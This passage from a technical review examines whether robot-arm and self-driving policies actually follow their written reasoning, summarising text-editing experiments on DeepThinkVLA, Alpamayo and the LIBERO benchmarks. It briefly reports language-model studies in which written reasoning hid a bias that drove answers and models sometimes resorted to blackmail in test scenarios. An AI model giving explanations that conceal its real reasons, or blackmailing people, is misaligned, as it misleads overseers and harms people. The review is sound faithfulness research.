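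Visual changes also hurt performance most in Wu and colleagues' tests. When they altered the camera viewpoint and background, their policy succeeded in only 45% of attempts even with their remedy, compared with 94% to 97% on familiar tasks. Rewording the instruction hurt performance much less, but it revealed some wrong movements that they attributed to spurious links between words and objects. In those cases a word may well have influenced the arm, but not through its ordinary meaning.

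*RoboThink* (2026) describes this kind of failure as execution drifting from a correct plan. It argues that training a policy to reason doesn't solve this, because the reasoning is then fixed in the network's weights and can't correct a drift that training didn't include.

In driving, unfamiliar hazards can cause a more worrying mismatch between a policy's text and its path. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real driving scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would yield, but its path involved steering without slowing down. Another policy, whose reinforcement learning rewarded only path accuracy, generated text saying it should slow down and then sped up.

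Google's Gemini judged the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's text properly accounted for the added hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path did so in 15.4%. Both responded to the hazard and matched each other in only 4.6%. The numbers of scenes are small, and none of the policies had trained on AI-generated images, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary driving. But poor motor skill is unlikely to explain why a car accelerates after generating a plan to slow down, since braking is easy.

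### Decisions taken by another route

The way developers produce training text makes it easy for a policy to learn a decision and its explanation separately. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) reproduces a prompt for writing robot reasoning, in which a language model receives a task and the actions a robot has already executed successfully, then writes reasoning to justify each one. The model must not write "I choose action XYZ because ..." and must instead give the reason first, with the action as its consequence. The result is an after-the-fact explanation written to look like a plan.

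Foutter and colleagues prepared their driving data in a similar way. They gave Gemini the camera image, the path the car drove over the next six seconds, and a chart of its speed, and told it to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning the path or the chart. As with the texts added to DeepThinkVLA's demonstrations, a policy can learn to reproduce these justifications and still choose its path directly from the image.

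*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) illustrates how simply a policy can choose its movements without following a plan. Its tests on a physical SO101 arm first ensured that the policy had the motor skills for its tasks, so that any remaining failures would point to higher-level problems. The policy behaved mostly as if it were replaying fixed trajectories. In standard settings it succeeded consistently by using visual cues, such as grasping when it detected a particular colour and stopping when the target place was occupied. If such a policy also wrote "The red block is next, so pick it up", the sentence would match the movement only until someone rearranged the colours.

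Foutter and colleagues' comparison of 200 driving samples bears on the same possibility, though less directly. The annotator sorted pairs of Alpamayo's explanations, from before and after reinforcement learning, into six groups by whether the explanation had improved, got worse, changed from one plausible text to another, changed from one poor text to another, stayed the same and correct, or stayed the same and incorrect. For each group, Foutter and colleagues counted how often the newer version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways position and distance along the road.

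Sideways position improved most reliably when the explanation had improved too, but it also improved when the annotator preferred the old explanation or found the two equally poor. When the old and new explanations were of similar quality, the gains in distance along the road were about the same whether or not the explanations fitted the scene. The older version did better only when the explanation had changed and neither explanation fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples split among six groups.

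The result is also compatible with a faithful plan. If both versions output "stop at the line" and the newer one brakes more like a human, the path improves while the text stays the same. Reinforcement learning would then have improved only how the decision is carried out. Cases where the text got worse and the path got better are harder to explain this way, but even there, the path can move closer to the human's without any change in the decision that the text describes.

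### Grasping and releasing

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of mismatches between a robot arm's stated plans and its movements. They ran DeepThinkVLA, the policy that writes a new text before every ten movements, through 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus. Using keywords, they found an intent to grasp or release in 81.12% of its texts. They then read the gap between the gripper's fingers from the simulator, before the text and during the ten movements after it, and ignored changes of 2 mm or less.

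The fingers moved in the stated direction after 9.0% of these intents and in the opposite direction after 14.9%. After the other 76.1%, they moved no more than 2 mm. Only 37.5% of the movements larger than 2 mm were in the stated direction.

The large share of texts without finger movement is weak evidence against the policy, because the measure counts only movements within ten steps of each text. Suppose a robot writes "grasp the bowl" six times while approaching the bowl and closes its fingers after the sixth. It then writes "release the bowl on the plate" six times while approaching the plate and opens its fingers after the sixth. The robot has done everything it wrote, but it scores only two out of twelve, or 17%. A robot also scores zero for writing "grasp the bowl" when it is already holding the bowl. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 78.9% of its attempts, so its fingers must usually have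 closed and opened when the task required it.

After an intent to release, the fingers closed more often than they opened (23.7% of cases against 8.7%). Combined with the overall figures, this means that they closed after only 9% to 10% of the intents to grasp, so they were more than twice as likely to close after a text about releasing as after one about grasping. The scoring rule doesn't explain this, because it favours agreement. Fingers that opened wide enough at any point in the ten steps counted as following an intent to release. They counted as contradicting it only if they were more than 2 mm narrower than before even at their widest.

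Some contradictions could nevertheless be harmless. The invented cases below show how a sensible robot could lose marks.

| Situation | Text | Fingers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm is still approaching the bowl | "Grasp the bowl" | stay open | no movement |
| The robot already holds the bowl | "Grasp the bowl and lift it" | stay closed | no movement |
| The fingers began to close just before the new text | "Release the bowl on the plate" | finish closing | opposite movement |
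| The robot needs to pull a drawer handle | "Open the drawer" | close on the handle | opposite movement, if "open" counts as a word for releasing |

The third case might account for much of the pattern. If the text moves on to the next subtask just as the gripper begins to grasp, the gripper will regularly be closing while the text describes releasing. Karnik and colleagues give an example in which the text was ahead of the movement. DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a moka pot and planned to put it on the stove, while its gripper was empty and hovering above the pot. Closing the gripper at that moment would be correct, even though it would contradict the text.

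Such errors were common. According to a vision-language model that checked the texts, only 69.3% of the claims about what the gripper held and 68.8% of the choices of action were correct. A policy that closely followed such inaccurate text would presumably fail often. This one mostly succeeds, which suggests that the fingers' movements depend more on the images than on the text, though these percentages alone don't establish that.

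A fairer measure would start from the movements and count how often the fingers closed with no grasp announced in the text since they last opened. It would also help to score grasps of objects separately from pulls on handles, and to leave out movements that began before the text.

### What a count of mismatches can show

Counting mismatches shows how well the text predicts movement, even if we learn nothing about why they differ. After "release" appeared in DeepThinkVLA's text, the fingers opened within the next ten steps in fewer than one case in ten. A count can also refute the claim that the text alone settles a decision and the arm reliably carries it out, since mismatches on that decision would then be rare. A clear exception, where the plan was possible, the movement was easy and there was enough time to make it, is evidence that something besides the meaning of the text affected what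 the robot did.

A robot's failure rate doesn't show how much its written plan influenced its movements. Suppose two robots each fail to pick up the object named in their plans 40% of the time. One always reaches for the named object but has a poor grip. The other chooses an object from the camera image without using its plan, and happens to choose the named one 60% of the time. Recordings would help tell them apart, because the first robot would always fail next to the named object, while the second would go to the wrong one. But even a robot that always reaches for the named object could be choosing it from the camera image alone.

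A shared cause can make a robot's text and movements disagree as well as agree. In DeepThinkVLA, both the text and the fingers probably depend on how near the gripper is to the object, and the text reaches the next stage of the task a little early. That would explain the counts of fingers closing while the text says "release", without the word causing them to close. The counts would look the same whether the words had no effect on the fingers or a modest effect that the images usually outweighed.

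To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the text while keeping the images the same. Karnik and colleagues replaced DeepThinkVLA's text on LIBERO-Plus and found no significant change in task success. But Trinh and colleagues found that corrupting the same policy's text lowered its success on LIBERO-Goal, so the text can affect what the arm does, even though the fingers rarely make the movements it describes.

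## How can editing the text show what the text causes?

To find out whether a robot's stated plan caused its movement, an experimenter changes the text and leaves everything else alone:

1. Let the policy write its text, then pause it before it generates a movement.
2. Replace, alter or delete the text.
3. Keep the images, the instruction and the random seed the same.
4. Have the policy generate a movement from the edited text.
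5. Compare this movement with the one it generates from its original text.

The random seed matters because some policies use chance. Alpamayo's action generator, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into a path, so it can produce two different paths from identical inputs. The seed is the number from which the program derives the noise. If both runs use the same seed, they start from the same noise ε, and the effect of the edit at one moment is

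effect = a(z′, o, ε) − a(z, o, ε)

where *a* is the movement, *o* the observation, *z* the original text and *z′* the edited text.

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues carried out step 2 differently for each policy. For Alpamayo, they replaced all the text between the opening and closing markers and had the network process the new words one token at a time, as if it had generated them. ORION writes its text as answers to three questions, so they replaced each answer. The action generator then received the new text along with the original image data.

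In the open-loop version of the experiment, the robot never executes the movement generated after the edit. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses this version to study edits to the instruction. It records a policy's inputs at every decision in one successful LIBERO attempt, then generates the actions again under the original and the edited instructions, using the same initial noise, so each comparison is between matched states. In the closed-loop version, the robot executes the movement, which shows whether the edit matters for the task. But the images differ after the first such movement, so later comparisons are between attempts that only started the same way. The experimenter also has to repeat the edit each time the policy writes a new text.

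### Precedents in language models

The method comes from research on language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues left the reasoning unedited and changed the prompt to include worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its written reasoning justified them on other grounds and didn't mention the examples. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such cues shifted answers by up to 36%.

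In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made four kinds of edits to a model's written reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks. Each kind was meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

Two of the edits tested whether the model had settled its answer before it finished reasoning. In the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In the second, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One problem required taking 24% of 30%, and changing 24% to 20% clearly influenced the answer. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

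The other two edits tested whether reasoning helps because of something other than its content. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that more tokens allow. The dots did not improve accuracy. They also had another model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the original wording carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. They cautioned that they could not be sure their four edits covered every possibility, because they had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers.

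Their simplest score is the rate at which answers change when the model reasons first. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that some models' answers depend on the order of the options, which can distort this score. A model that picks answers partly by their position will change many of them for reasons unrelated to what it wrote.

More recent work has found that models often correct errors introduced into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open-weight models and let each model continue from the edited point. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with a phrase such as "wait". An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its text, because the model may have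 noticed the error. Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed the expressions of doubt, so even an edit that preserves the meaning can make answers worse.

The other problem is that a model may respond weakly to text it would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which language models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other contexts had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. With only handwritten sentences, they would have badly underestimated the influence of the text. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*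 (2025) similarly recommends methods that avoid edits unlike the text a model normally encounters.

The first problem is less serious for many robot policies. If an experimenter replaces all of DeepThinkVLA's text, the network fills its action slots immediately and cannot write "wait" first. The second problem, that an unnatural step can disturb the network, applies fully to robots and may be worse for them because they have learned from a narrow range of stock phrases. *LIFT* (2025) proposes cutting off the reasoning to avoid this disturbance. But for a policy that has always written something before it moved, having no text may be the most unnatural input.

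### What each edit tests

Experiments on robot arms have mainly used five kinds of edit. The examples below are in the style of DeepThinkVLA's text.

| Edit | Example | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no text | The policy needs its text to perform as it does. |
| Gibberish | meaningless characters | The text has to make sense, and its presence alone is not enough. |
| One false claim | "is now holding the bowl" becomes "is now not holding the bowl" | The policy uses that claim. |
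| Swapped object names | "stove" becomes "cream cheese box" throughout | The named object determines where the arm goes. |
| Correct replacement | accurate text in place of mistaken text | Correcting the text corrects the movement. |

Deleting a robot's text and replacing it with gibberish are most informative when used together. If the robot does worse with gibberish but equally well with no text, its own text wasn't helping at that moment, and the gibberish interfered. If it does worse with both, its text was probably useful, or else both inputs were too unfamiliar for it. Neither edit specifies a movement, so neither can show that the text's meaning affects what the robot does.

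A false claim does call for a particular movement, at least in principle. Karnik and colleagues inverted one category of claim at a time: what the gripper holds, which object is which, where things are, or what to do next. They left the rest of the text unchanged, which isolates the edited claim but can make the text contradict itself. For example, a robot might read that it isn't holding the bowl and then that it should put the bowl on the plate. If it puts the bowl on the plate, it has followed the second statement but not the first.

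Swapping an object's name throughout the text avoids most of these contradictions. Trinh and colleagues picked each replacement at random from a list of objects in all four LIBERO suites and used it for every mention of the original object. They could also make the same edit to the instruction, which isn't possible with most other edits. Shuffling the order of sentences, for example, doesn't change an instruction that has only one.

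Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA an instruction that named the wrong object. At every decision, they also had the policy write a text from the correct instruction and the current image, then passed that text to the action generator along with the wrong instruction. Only the inserted text named the right goal, so if the robot moved towards that goal more often than under the wrong instruction alone, the difference is hard to explain unless the text influenced its actions. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the edit removes a misleading text as well as supplying a correct one. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that pairing the wrong instruction with an empty text would separate the two effects, but they didn't run that test.

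Correct replacement is also the edit closest to what a supervisor would do. It measures actionability, which is how much correcting the text changes the robot's movement in the intended direction.

### Putting the same text back

Inserting text can disturb a policy even if the words are right, because the program may add a stray space, split a word into different tokens, or process the text in a different order. To check for this, an experimenter can remove the policy's own text and reinsert it unchanged. If the robot's movement changes at all, the insertion procedure caused the difference.

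Nguyen and colleagues ran this control on all three of their driving policies and report exactly zero difference in all 24 experiments. In their appendix, however, they report identical paths only for the two Alpamayo models. ORION's paths differed by up to 2 millimetres at three seconds, which they attribute to rounding in the graphics processor. When Alpamayo-1.5 drove with its own text reinserted, it had travelled an average of 0.6 metres less after 5.9 seconds than in the ordinary run (95% interval 0 to 1.2 metres less). Their invented obstacles held the car back by 15 to 20 metres, so the procedure can't account for those results.

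Trinh and colleagues' experiment was less well controlled. DeepThinkVLA's text has a marker at each end. Their program copied the text with its markers and then added its own, so each marker appeared twice in the conditions with inserted text but only once when the policy wrote normally. Trinh and colleagues compared the two procedures at a single moment in one task. Reinserting the policy's own text changed the first action by at most 0.024, about a quarter of its largest arm-motion component (0.092).

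A quarter may not be negligible, because a robot makes up to thirty such decisions in an attempt. Trinh and colleagues did not measure how the doubled markers affected task success. They argue that the markers couldn't have steered the arm towards the right goal because the markers contain no information about any goal. This is a good argument for the direction of their main result, but not for the sizes of the effects. Inserting text could itself cause part of the harm that they attribute to false text. Reinserting the policy's own text throughout whole attempts would show how much.

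### When the edit changes nothing

If a robot behaves the same after its text is edited, it may not use the text, or it may not have needed the text in that situation because the image or the instruction supplied the goal. To rule out those other sources, Trinh and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't supply the goal, and corrupted the instruction as well.

The edited plan may also be impossible to carry out. Most of the names on Trinh and colleagues' list refer to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene. In the five recordings they inspected, the robot still turned on the stove in the three attempts whose text named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot and a carton of milk), but not in the other two. Five recordings prove little, but the robot may have succeeded in those three because it couldn't be misdirected to an object that wasn't there.

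The sample may also be too small. Suppose a policy succeeds in 86 of 100 attempts with its own text, and in 86 of a separate 100 attempts with edited text. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points, in each direction. The edit could therefore have lowered the robot's true success rate by nearly 10 points, even though the two measured rates are identical.

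Pairing the episodes makes the comparison more precise. Karnik and colleagues, whose policy had the 86% success rate used here, ran the same 100 episodes under every condition. In a paired comparison, an episode that is easy enough to succeed either way, or hard enough to fail either way, adds no noise. Only the episodes whose outcome changes do. If *b* is the share that succeed only with the original text, *c* the share that succeed only with the edited text, and *n* the number of episodes, the standard error becomes

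√((b + c − (c − b)²) / n)

When Karnik and colleagues inverted the claims about what the gripper held, success was 87%, one point higher than with the original text, with an interval from 4 points lower to 6 points higher. An interval that narrow implies that only six or seven of the 100 episodes changed outcome, compared with about 24 if the outcomes in the two conditions were unrelated. To get the same precision using a separate set of episodes for each condition, they would have needed about 370 episodes in each set.

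For all seven edits, the interval for the change in task success included zero. This is good evidence against a large loss of success on those tasks, but it doesn't show that the text had no effect, because even with pairing the experiments could not have detected a loss of two or three points. Task success is also a coarse measure. After an edit, between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands differed from those in the original run, though some may have differed only because the arm was by then in another position.

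Running more episodes doesn't always help, because in a deterministic simulation like Trinh and colleagues', repeating an episode gives exactly the same result. They therefore averaged the results for each of ten tasks and compared the ten averages in pairs. If an edit had no effect, the chance of all ten moving in the predicted direction would be 1 in 1,024, so ten tasks are enough to establish a large and consistent effect, but too few for subtler questions. Before their main run, they calculated that one planned comparison had only a 39% chance of detecting the expected difference, and dropped the significance test for it.

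### When the edit changes the movement

If editing the text changes the movement, and reinserting the original text doesn't, then the text had some influence, but not necessarily through its meaning. ORION slowed as much for shuffled words as for the original sentences, as described earlier, and even the number of words mattered. Over the next three seconds, it planned to go 0.23 metres further than with its own text when each answer contained "depicts" repeated three times, and 3.7 metres less when the word was repeated 150 times. An experimenter who replaced a short text with a long warning about a pedestrian might therefore think the car slowed because of what the warning said, when it slowed because of the warning's length.

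If a policy acts on the meaning of an edit, the edit's effect should disappear when its words are shuffled or replaced with filler of the same length, and persist when it is paraphrased. Nguyen and colleagues also inserted texts with opposite meanings. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "Accelerate" should move a car's path in opposite directions if the policy acts on their meaning, but there is no reason to expect this if the policy is only reacting to strange text. Alpamayo-1.5 passed this test.

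A fall in task success is particularly ambiguous for robot arms. When an edit replaces "stove" with "cream cheese box", a robot may fail to turn on the stove because it followed the edited text and picked up the box, or because the edit confused it and it waved its arm about. Trinh and colleagues suggest also scoring the swapped goal wherever the scene allows it, which would distinguish the two cases.

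### Editing the scene

Testing whether a stated reason is true requires changing the scene, not just the text. If a car writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, researchers can remove the pedestrian, let the policy write a new text, and check whether the stated reason and the braking both disappear. If the car still brakes, something else made it brake. If it stops braking but its text still mentions a pedestrian, the text doesn't show what the car responds to.

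Turpin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with biased prompts, and the bias changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Such tests need to include some edits that should change the decision. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) altered single premises in logic problems given to a language model. By the end of training, the model was right in 96.81% of cases when the edit left the correct answer the same, but in only 20.87% when the edit changed it. A model could achieve the first figure by ignoring the edits. For the same reason, a test that repaints a parked car to check that a driving policy stays steady should also remove the pedestrian to check that it responds.

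Few researchers have run a matched test of this kind on robots. Nguyen and colleagues came close by simulating three junctions, each once with a red light and once with a green one. But they report the red and green runs separately and don't count how often the text and the speed changed together.

Even a perfect result would leave the causal question open, because a text that merely accompanies the movement would change along with the scene too. Combining the two kinds of edit can settle it. Let *o′* be the changed scene and *z′* the text that the policy writes for it. With the noise fixed, the total change in the movement splits into two parts:

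a(o′, z′) − a(o, z) = [a(o′, z) − a(o, z)] + [a(o′, z′) − a(o′, z)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the scene while the policy keeps its old text, so it measures the direct path. The second is the effect of then updating the text.

Macar and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They gave it a hint that favoured a wrong answer, selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint, and moved sentences from that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The hint had influenced the answer through the text, so text can cause a decision without explaining it.

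In both invented policies from earlier, the probability of reaching for the cup falls by 90 percentage points when the cup and the bowl trade places and the policy writes a new plan. The direct path accounts for 75 of those points in policy A and 15 in policy B, and the new plan accounts for the rest.

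## What happens when a robot arm's plan is rewritten?

Rewriting a robot arm's written plan can greatly change what the arm does. In one experiment, when the instruction named the wrong object, giving the policy correct text raised its success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%. In another, the same policy did about as well with gibberish or no text as with its own reasoning. Differences in the instructions, tasks and edits explain much of this disagreement, but probably not all.

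### One correction from a person

Some of the earliest evidence came from letting people fix a robot's mistakes. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski and colleagues revisited their policy's hardest tasks on a physical WidowX arm. The robot had to put a mushroom in a tall cup, pick up unfamiliar objects, and pick up any object that wasn't yellow. Without human help, it succeeded in 32% of attempts.

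They then let an operator interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten text for five steps. Success rose to 80%, according to Trinh and colleagues.

The operator also gave the robot information it lacked. In one failure, the policy mistook a hammer for a screwdriver, and an operator who points out where the screwdriver is has solved the hardest part of that task. To test whether policies without reasoning could use the same help, Zawalski and colleagues had ChatGPT work the operator's remarks into the instructions for OpenVLA and RT-2-X. Neither improved as much as the reasoning policy. This suggests that corrections work better in the reasoning text than in the instruction, but the policies also differ in other ways. A closer comparison would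 have added the remarks to the reasoning policy's instruction without editing its reasoning.

This policy's text may also have been unusually easy to act on. It includes a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move left", which the developers derived for the training data from the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps. The phrase therefore gave the network information about the coming action that the image might not provide, so learning to use it could have improved the network's predictions. DeepThinkVLA's training text came from models describing the scene and the next subtask, and its fingers rarely make the movements described in its text. A correction that works well in this policy's text may therefore have little effect in another's.

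### The right plan with the wrong instruction

Trinh and colleagues tested what DeepThinkVLA does when its instruction and its reasoning name different objects. They used the object swap described earlier on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which share one tabletop. The policy attempted each task 20 times with each of three random seeds, for a total of 600 attempts per condition.

| | Correct reasoning text | Wrong object in the reasoning text |
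|---|---|---|
| **Correct instruction** | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| **Wrong object in the instruction** | 59.3% | 11.5% |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the policy wrote its own text from its instruction. In the top-right cell, the program swapped the object names in each new text before the policy acted on it. In the bottom-left cell, the program inserted the text that the policy writes when given the correct instruction.

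When the instruction was wrong and only the text specified the right goal, correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points. When the instruction was correct, wrong object names in the text lowered success by 20.8 points. The text therefore influenced the arm through its meaning, with correct object names moving the arm towards the right goal.

The instruction affected success more than the text did. Correcting the instruction raised success by 38.0 points when the text was right and by 65.0 points when the text was wrong. These comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because the instruction and the text usually named the same wrong object in the bottom-right cell but conflicted in the top-right cell.

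The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These five show the range:

| Task | Both correct | Only reasoning wrong | Only instruction wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 100.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 98.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 30.0% |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 96.7% | 98.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100.0% | 78.3% | 66.7% | 48.3% |
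| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 91.7% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

For the stove, the reasoning mattered more than the instruction, since the robot did much better with only the instruction wrong than with only the reasoning wrong. For the wine bottle, correct reasoning made up for a wrong instruction in only one attempt in ten. Oddly, the robot succeeded in nearly half its attempts at the plate task when neither text was supposed to name the right objects. It may fall back on a familiar movement when the instruction is impossible. Some swaps may also have barely changed the request, because the list of replacements contains both "bowl" and "black bowl", and both "cream cheese" and "cream cheese box". Each task had only three wrong instructions, one per seed, so one such swap could raise the task's score considerably.

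### A prediction that failed

Trinh and colleagues planned the fourth condition, which paired a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, after measuring the other three. Before running it, they wrote down their test, their prediction and how they would interpret each possible result. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing a test or an interpretation to suit the data.

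They tested whether correct reasoning helped when the instruction was wrong. For each of ten tasks, they subtracted the success rate with wrong reasoning from the rate with correct reasoning. They ranked the differences by size, from 1 to 10, and added up the ranks of the positive ones. They had decided to count a total of 45 or more as significant. All ten differences were positive, so the total was 55, the highest possible. If the text has no effect, the probability of that total is 1 in 1,024. The 95% interval for the average improvement is 31.7 to 63.8 points.

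They had supposed that the reasoning, rather than the instruction, determines which object the arm goes for, so they expected correct reasoning to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of its normal level. The gap was 38.0 points. They had agreed in advance that their hypothesis would be falsified if this gap was at least as large as the drop in success from altered reasoning, which was 20.8 points.

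They had also expected a wrong instruction with correct reasoning to do less harm than a correct instruction with wrong reasoning. It did 17.2 points more harm, with an interval from 2.5 to 30.7. They had dropped the significance test for this comparison before the run.

Correct reasoning improved the score on all ten tasks by 47.8 points, recovering 56% of the 85.8 points lost when both the instruction and the reasoning were wrong. Without the prediction, this improvement might have seemed to support the stronger hypothesis. The remaining gap may reflect the wrong instruction's influence on the arm, but some of it could come from the conflict between the two texts or from the doubled markers in the inserted text. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Trinh and colleagues no longer use these results to rank the instruction against the reasoning.

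### Where false text does harm

In an earlier round of experiments, Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the reasoning on all four LIBERO suites, with the instruction correct. Success fell by these amounts:

| Suite | Loss of success |
|---|---|
| Goal | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | 6.2 points |
| Long | 4.7 points |
| Object | 3.2 points |

They ran no significance tests on these figures, which come from an older software set-up. They measured the 20.8-point Goal loss reported above after rebuilding that set-up.

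The pattern makes sense given what the policy can learn from the scene. Every LIBERO-Spatial task ends with a bowl on a plate, so a policy can infer most of the task without using its text. On LIBERO-Long, nearly every task has its own scene, so the scene usually indicates the task. The small loss on LIBERO-Object is more surprising, because language is supposed to specify the object there. But each of its ten tasks also has its own scene, so the policy could have learned from the demonstrations which object goes with each scene.

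These losses also put a rough limit on the harm done by the insertion procedure itself. If the doubled markers lowered success equally in every suite and the false names never helped, the markers could account for at most 3.2 points, or about a sixth of the loss on LIBERO-Goal. The cabinet task also suggests that the procedure did little harm, since the robot did as well there with swapped names as with its own text.

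Trinh and colleagues also shuffled the sentences, reversed direction words, inserted random tokens, padded the text, and had a language model write plausible but wrong reasoning, but swapping object names did the most damage. Karnik and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the work as finding that DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms, the order of the steps or the coherence of the text. If so, the action generator may use little more than the name of a target from about fifty words of reasoning. The text would then help to determine which object the arm goes for, but not how or in what order it carries out the task.

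### The same policy with gibberish

Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's text, but they kept the instruction correct throughout and used LIBERO-Plus, the harder version of the benchmark. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text.

| Reasoning text | Success | Change from the policy's own text (95% interval) | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | | |
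| Correct text | 89% | −2 to +8 points | 19.1% |
| Inverted claims about what the gripper holds | 87% | −4 to +6 | 26.7% |
| Altered object identities | 87% | −5 to +7 | 25.8% |
| Inverted spatial claims | 88% | −3 to +8 | 24.2% |
| Inverted choice of action | 91% | 0 to +10 | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | −1 to +9 | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 0 to +10 | 18.6% |

All seven replacements scored slightly higher than the policy's own text, but none of the differences is statistically significant. All seven were compared with the same run, so a few unlucky failures in that run would make every replacement look better.

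The edits changed the gripper commands, but the changes did not match the edited text. Changing "grasp" to "release" should have affected the gripper more than any other edit, yet it altered fewer commands than gibberish did. Karnik and colleagues also measured how far the gripper advanced towards the object that the task required. If the arm followed the plan, changing the objects named in it should have made the gripper advance less. The gripper instead advanced about half a millimetre more, a difference well within what chance would produce, and no other edit had a detectable effect on this measure.

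Correcting the text could do little to improve the choice of object, because 94.4% of DeepThinkVLA's claims about object identity were already right, according to the model that checked its reasoning. Most of DeepThinkVLA's mistakes were about what the gripper held and what to do next, and Karnik and colleagues found no sign that the arm follows those parts of the text. The result was similar in a much larger run, where success went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes when their monitor improved the reasoning.

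### Why do the two experiments disagree?

The two headline results aren't directly comparable, because Trinh and colleagues found their 47.8-point gain when the instruction was wrong, and Karnik and colleagues never gave the policy a wrong instruction. Karnik and colleagues' result should be compared with the losses that Trinh and colleagues found when only the reasoning was wrong.

The correct instruction may also explain why the policy managed with gibberish or no text, since it still supplies the information that those edits remove. A false object name, however, contradicts the instruction. A policy could therefore do without its reasoning and still be misled by it. This would fit most of the results from both groups, including the weak effects that Trinh and colleagues found for edits that leave object names alone. The results still conflict on altered object names, which lowered performance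 by up to 19.3 points in one experiment and had no detectable effect in the other.

The mix of tasks explains part of that conflict. Trinh and colleagues' largest loss came from LIBERO-Goal, where language alone sets the goal, while Karnik and colleagues drew on a benchmark that covers all four suites. They don't report how many of the 100 episodes came from each, but their larger run was divided almost evenly. With an even division, Trinh and colleagues' figures predict an average loss of

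(19.3 + 6.2 + 4.7 + 3.2) / 4 = 8.35 points

The mix of tasks doesn't seem to be enough to explain Karnik and colleagues' result for altered object identities, where the interval's upper limit is a loss of 5 points. Even if none of the 100 episodes had come from the Goal suite and they had been split evenly among the other three, the predicted loss would be 4.7 points, only just inside the interval.

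Sample size may explain some of the remaining difference. Karnik and colleagues' result has an uncertainty interval of −5 to +7, and the 8.35-point loss is also uncertain because it comes from ten tasks per suite. The true loss on a mixed set of tasks could be smaller than 8.35 points, and a loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected in 100 episodes.

The two groups also altered object names differently. Trinh and colleagues replaced every mention of an object, while Karnik and colleagues changed only the claims about object identity, so the correct name could have survived elsewhere, such as in the command at the end of the text. If the action generator mainly uses the text to find the name of its target, one surviving mention might be enough to identify the correct object. This is the most plausible explanation for the rest of the gap, but it needs a test that applies both edits to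 the same episodes.

Differences between the benchmarks weaken the whole comparison. Karnik and colleagues varied textures, lighting and distracting objects, and DeepThinkVLA's success rate with its own text was 86%, against 97.3% in Trinh and colleagues' main experiment. A lower starting success rate leaves fewer attempts that changed text could cause to fail. If the loss shrinks in proportion to that rate, the predicted 8.35 points become about 7.4, which is still outside the interval. But nobody knows whether it does. Extra objects could make a false name more harmful by giving the arm something else to pick up, and unfamiliar lighting could make the policy rely on its text either more or less.

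The two studies may have tested different versions of the policy. Karnik and colleagues used the version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues say only that they used the released checkpoint. The 8.35 points are therefore a rough guide to what should have happened on LIBERO-Plus, which makes the conflict less certain.

### A policy that depends on its plan

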